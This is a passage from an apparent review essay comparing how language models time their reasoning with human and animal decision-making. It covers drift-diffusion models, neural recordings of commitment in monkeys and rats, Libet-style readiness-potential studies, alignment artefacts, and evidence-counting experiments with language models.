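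The effort experiments can't settle whether there is a real link between tokens and effort. Vankov and colleagues take the small effect on accuracy as evidence against one, while Hu and Wang take the stable correlations as evidence for one. Neither conclusion follows if the effort setting hardly changes how much a model writes.

Comparing training methods provides a better test. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment in which models that learned by imitating other models' reasoning had an average correlation with human times of 0.34. The models they imitated, which had learned through rewards for correct answers, averaged 0.64. Copying the style of long reasoning was evidently not enough to preserve the match. This fits the maze experiment by Palod and colleagues, whose model also learned by imitation and wrote at length on some very easy mazes. But DeepSeek-V3's result on Arthur's stories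 shows that a weak match can appear without specialised training in reasoning.

### When people give up

Wang found that five models produced longer reasoning on ARC puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. To look for a difference that the usual correlations would miss, Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People who solved it had spent about 27% longer than people who failed, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 31% longer than their successful ones. In a joint analysis, the ratio of failed to successful length was 1.9 times as high for models as for people.

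Some people seem to have given up early. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, the median person made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Wang concludes that people and models respond to the same difficulties but differ in when they persist.

The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning. For relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analysed people and models separately, and the contrast appeared only in the joint analysis. That result is fragile because each model made only five to eight errors on the task. On ARC, failures far outnumbered successes. DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of 298 puzzles and another model, QwQ-32B, failed 380 of 400, according to Wang's supplementary tables.

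The data also include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the successes and failures on a puzzle come from different models. Repeated attempts by a single model would be a cleaner test. *Don't Overthink it* favors shorter attempts at the same question, which suggests that this test would give the same result.

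## How far can this timing be compared with biological decisions?

People's response times and models' token counts can rise and fall together even if people and models reach decisions in different ways. Research on biological decisions allows a closer comparison because it includes a mathematical account of how a decision ends and recordings of brain activity as it ends. Several of its methods also work on language models, but the times it measures don't apply to them, and nothing in a language model corresponds to the moment when a person becomes aware of wanting to act.

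### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until the total is large enough to settle the choice. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, write the change in the total, X, over a very short time dt as

dX = v dt + σ dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct option. The second term is noise, a random fluctuation dW whose size depends on σ. The decision ends when X reaches one of two bounds, which Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, place at a and −a, one for each option. Seeing the stimulus and making the movement also take time, so

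response time = decision time + non-decision time

If the noise is 1 and the total starts at zero, midway between the bounds, the standard results are

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases.

| Drift | Bound | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 0.95 |
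| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

A higher bound makes decisions slower and more accurate, while stronger evidence makes them faster and more accurate. A long response time alone could therefore mean a cautious person or a hard question, but time and accuracy together can distinguish the two.

Non-decision time can be a large part of total response time. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at about 0.32 and 0.29 seconds for two monkeys that judged which way a field of dots was moving. If the first decision in the table took 0.76 seconds, the response would come after about 1.06 seconds, and treating that as the decision time would overestimate it by about 40%.

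The bound can also be expressed in log-odds. For someone who knows the drift v but not which option is correct, a total of X means log-odds of 2vX, so the first row describes a person who stops at log-odds of 2. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) found that neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex approximate this strategy. Zhang and colleagues also use a threshold of 2 for language models, but researchers apply it afterwards, whereas reaching a bound ends the decision process. The model keeps writing after it crosses the threshold, and its preference can fall back below it.

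### Finding commitment in neural recordings

As a monkey judges the moving dots, the average firing rate of some neurons in its lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex, gradually rises or falls. Many neuroscientists interpreted these ramps as the running total of evidence. In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that sudden jumps at different times on different trials would produce the same average, as they do in averaged confidence curves for language models. They fitted both models to individual trials and found that the step model described roughly three-quarters of the neurons better than the gradual accumulation model did.

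Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"* that this result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that steps explained existing data less well.

The dispute is hard to resolve from single neurons because they fire so irregularly, so Steinemann and colleagues recorded up to 203 at once and combined their activity into one signal. On individual decisions, this signal wandered up and down. Its variance across trials grew with time, and its values at different moments were correlated about as strongly as the drift-diffusion model predicts. These two patterns alone don't rule out steps, because steps up or down at random times can produce them too.

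Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, tried to identify when a rat committed to a choice on each trial. The rat kept its head still while loudspeakers on its left and right played clicks for 0.2 to 1 second, then turned towards the side that had played more clicks. It could not respond until 1.5 seconds after putting its nose in the starting port, so its movement didn't reveal when it had decided.

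The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and striatum, and used a neural network to describe how the activity changed. At first, the clicks drove the activity. Later, the activity changed almost independently of new clicks, and the change occurred in a different combination of neurons. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (2022) reports a similar switch at commitment in the motor and premotor cortex.

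To find the time of the switch, Luo and colleagues built a drift-diffusion model in which each neuron has two weights, w₁ for before the total reaches a bound and w₂ for afterwards:

firing rate before commitment = f(w₁ × total + baseline)

firing rate after commitment = f(w₂ × total + baseline)

The function f keeps the rate positive. A neuron with equal weights appears to ramp up to the bound, while one with a first weight near zero appears to step, so the same decision can produce both patterns. The commitment time is the time of the switch, inferred from all the recorded neurons together.

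The method found such a point in only 34.7% of trials. Its timing varied widely, and it sometimes came a second or more before the movement. If the point marks commitment, clicks after it should not affect the choice. Luo and colleagues checked this in 9,397 trials where the point fell at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks. Clicks before the point influenced the choice, and the influence dropped abruptly to zero after it.

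The estimate uses the timing of the clicks as well as the neurons' firing, so this test isn't fully independent of the model's assumption that clicks stop mattering at the bound. But two other predictions also held. Rats were less accurate in trials without a detectable commitment time, and the method found commitment more often when the evidence was stronger.

Language models don't clearly pass the same test of later evidence. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, inserting a sentence reversed most preferences, even among the most confident ones. But the sentence stated that another move was correct, which is much stronger evidence than a click.

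### Brain activity before a voluntary movement

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared brain activity with the moment people became aware of wanting to move. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins before voluntary movements. The researchers aligned the recordings to the start of muscle activity and averaged them over 40 movements.

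In sets of movements that participants described as spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the average time they reported deciding to move. In sets that included some planned movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding. The main data came from only five people, but later studies have generally confirmed the order of events.

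The meaning of the order is less certain, partly because the reported times are unreliable. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes a replication by Dominik and colleagues in which the reported time of awareness of wanting to move was 105 milliseconds later than in the original. The times participants gave for becoming aware of moving were also after the movement had begun. The wording of the instructions also affects the reports.

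Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, questioned what the readiness potential represents. They used an accumulator that leaks, so that its total decays unless something replenishes it:

change in total = steady push − leak × total + noise

When people know only that they should move at some point in the next several seconds, the push toward moving is weak, and random fluctuations largely determine when the total crosses the threshold. Movements therefore tend to come at the top of a fluctuation. If researchers align many trials to the movement and average them, they see a gradual rise, even if the decision was made only when the total crossed the threshold.

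If this account is right and the fluctuations are always present, people should respond fastest to an unexpected signal when the total is already near the threshold. In a second experiment, Schurger and colleagues found that fast responses followed a slow voltage change that had begun well before the signal, although people were not necessarily preparing to move at that moment.

*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people who skipped when told to. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips, which suggests that some regular preparation takes place in addition to fluctuations.

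A writer on an online forum has proposed looking for a readiness potential in language models, meaning an internal sign of a coming answer or action that appears before the answer or action is visible in the text. No experiment supports the proposal yet, and a search for such a signal could run into the same problem with alignment.

### How alignment can create an early signal

Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) used an artificial example in *Predict or classify* to show how large the problem can be. A walker moves one step left or right at random along a corridor with a light button at each end. The buttons have power only at rare, random moments, so most presses do nothing. The walker's current position therefore gives no information about which light will come on next.

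Rusconi and Valleriani collected the steps leading up to each flash, aligned them to the flash, and trained a classifier to tell left flashes from right ones. Its accuracy rose above 50% many steps before the flash and reached 100% at the flash. A walker that moves one step at a time must have been near the left wall shortly before the left light flashed. But walkers are often near the left wall without a light flashing, and aligning the data to flashes leaves those occasions out. When the walker could jump to any position at each step, accuracy stayed at 50%.

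Studies of language models run the same risk if they collect only the text just before an answer. Suppose a model's reasoning favours C for several sentences on 100 occasions. On 40 of them it then answers C, and on the other 60 it reconsiders and gives another answer. If the model never answers C without such a passage, a researcher who looks only at the text before the 40 C answers will find one every time, even though predicting C from such a passage would be right only 40% of the time.

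To avoid this, researchers can work forwards from the question, take a reading at every position, and count how often a signal for C is followed by a different final answer. Boppana and colleagues applied their probes forwards, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with their simple stopping rule. The rule's early signals were often wrong.

Commitment time relies on hindsight too, so it can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that a preference between two answers moves up or down at random at each of many tokens, and the model gives whichever answer is ahead at the end. Nothing in this process settles. But the arcsine law, a standard result about random walks, gives the chance that the last change of leader falls within the first fraction x of the run:

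chance = (2/π) × arcsin(√x)

The chance that the last change in the leading answer falls in the first quarter of the run is one-third, and the chance that it falls in the first half is one-half. A researcher who dated commitment by the last change would conclude that half of these runs had committed by the midpoint. An observer who bet on the leading answer at the midpoint would be right 75% of the time, because that answer would always win in half of the runs and would have an even chance in the rest.

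The median commitment time that Okcu and colleagues found was also close to the midpoint. Their model chose among more than two moves, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a median near the midpoint isn't enough to show that a model decided early. Comparing the real runs with random preferences that change at a similar rate would show how much of the lead still needs explaining.

### Adding up evidence in a language model

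*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with experiments like Luo and colleagues'. The study gave seven language models a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the basic version, with 40 letters, one target appeared about 22 times and the other about 18. The models had to wait for the last letter before answering, either directly or after reasoning.

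To find out how much each letter counted, the researchers fitted

score for A − score for B = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here x is 1 if the letter at that position is A, −1 if it is B and 0 otherwise. Every letter should count equally, so the weights w should all be the same. For the sequence A, A, A, B, B, equal weights of 1 give a total of 1, so A wins, but weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give a total of −1.1, so B wins.

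The direct answers resembled the second case. The first letter or so had a little extra influence, the middle letters had very little, and the last letters had the most. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, these answers were worse than a 50–50 guess except when the difference between the counts was largest. After reasoning, the letters had nearly equal influence and the answers improved.

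A decision that stops at a bound should favour early evidence, because evidence that arrives after the bound has no effect. The strong influence of the last letters therefore gives no sign that the models had committed partway through the sequence. A running total that gradually loses earlier evidence would favour recent letters, but Xue and colleagues caution that their weights describe only how the letters affect the answer and don't show that the model contains an accumulator.

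The reasoning doesn't look much like accumulation to a bound either. In the examples the researchers examined, models went back over the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. The number of reasoning tokens rose markedly with the number of letters but fell only weakly as the difference between the counts grew. In the drift-diffusion table, by contrast, doubling the drift cuts the mean decision time by more than a third. A model that recounts the whole sequence can't save much time when one letter is far ahead. The task asks for a count, though, so models might stop sooner on a task that only required them to gather enough evidence.

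In a separate test, models played ten games in one conversation without reasoning and were told after each one whether their answer was correct. They became more confident while assigning less probability to the correct letter. Rising confidence alone is therefore a poor sign that a model is accumulating evidence.

Xue and colleagues did not test whether the models' activations already held a running count before the reasoning began. If the count was already there, reasoning might help a model use it rather than create it. The models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, and no people took the test.

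*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) does include people, but in a different task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show it half the time. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then say which one is mostly red. People were right in about 61% of games, similar to the best models, while an ideal player would be right in 67.8%.

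Reasoning mainly helped models draw conclusions from the evidence. It reduced the accuracy lost at that stage by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy lost through poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Because the experimenters fixed the number of rounds, these results compare how people and models use evidence but don't measure when either would have decided.

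### Where the comparison breaks down

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, so harder decisions take longer. A standard language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can't add computation within a token when a decision is harder. If an answer forms at layer 18 instead of layer 25, the model doesn't respond sooner, so the layer isn't a response time. Some experimental architectures repeat layers and could behave differently.

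The source of the delay is also different. Luo and colleagues' rats had to wait for the clicks, however fast they could think. A language model usually has the whole question before it writes anything, and uses its tokens to work on it. Even in Xue and colleagues' task, the earlier letters stay in the conversation, so the model can go back and count them. A person solving a printed puzzle is in a similar position, so the reasoning problems from the previous section are a closer match than the click and dot experiments.

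Noise also enters differently. In the drift-diffusion model it affects the evidence at every moment, whereas in a language model it comes mainly from sampling tokens, which then become part of the input. If the model miscounts and writes "22 As", it can later treat that count as correct. People also write notes and reread them, but a rat listening to clicks can't do anything comparable.

Language models allow better experiments than brains do in one respect. Researchers can restart a model from almost exactly the same state as often as they like, and can change a single word while leaving everything else as it was. An animal is never in exactly the same state twice, so neuroscientists have to infer each decision time from a single run of the trial. This is partly why Luo and colleagues could find a decision time in only about a third of trials.

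Besides brain activity and movement, Libet's experiment needs the person's report of when they became aware of wanting to move. Studies of language models measure an internal preference and a written answer, but nothing that corresponds to this report. A sentence such as "I think it's C" shows when the text first expresses a preference, but it isn't evidence of when, or whether, the model became aware of one. Asking the model to state when it decided would only produce more generated text. The time between commitment and the start of the answer therefore doesn't reveal an unconscious decision, and comparing it with Libet's 350 milliseconds would be meaningless.

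### Comparisons that still work

Forced answering closely resembles a response-deadline experiment, in which people must answer as soon as a signal comes. Researchers vary the time of the signal and plot accuracy against it. In a drift-diffusion process without bounds, the person picks whichever option is ahead when the signal comes at time t. Accuracy is then the chance that a normal variable with mean v√t and standard deviation 1 is above zero, where v is the drift. With v = 1, accuracy is 69% at t = 0.25, 84% at t = 1 and 98% at t = 4. It rises smoothly even though the person never commits to an option before the signal.

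In both methods, a forced response shows only which option is ahead. But people need time to hear the signal and move, so their answers reflect somewhat older evidence. A model has no such delay, but the answer cue can affect its answer. Researchers can also test a model at every point in one run, whereas a person who has answered a question can't return to the same undecided state.

In the trade-off between speed and accuracy, a lower effort setting may act like a lower decision bound, making the language model stop sooner without changing how well it reasons up to that point. Carlon and colleagues' results mostly fit this, because most of lower effort's advantage came from stopping sooner. Their instruction to be concise looks more like a change in drift, because it improved accuracy even in unfinished runs. These are only analogies until someone fits a drift-diffusion model to the token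 counts and answers together.

Researchers can also measure when a decision ends separately from what was decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look at a neutral target when they had finished deciding, and to indicate their choice only later. A language model could write a neutral marker when it was ready to answer. Researchers could then check whether the model's preference stopped changing at that point, though the marker would not be a report of awareness.

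Luo and colleagues' test of whether later evidence still affects a choice may be the most useful one to borrow. Researchers could give a model facts one at a time, let it reason between them, and find the commitment time in the finished run. They could then restart the model from saved points and reverse one fact from before or after that time, choosing facts that are equally informative. If the model had committed in the same sense as the rats, only the earlier reversals would affect its answer.
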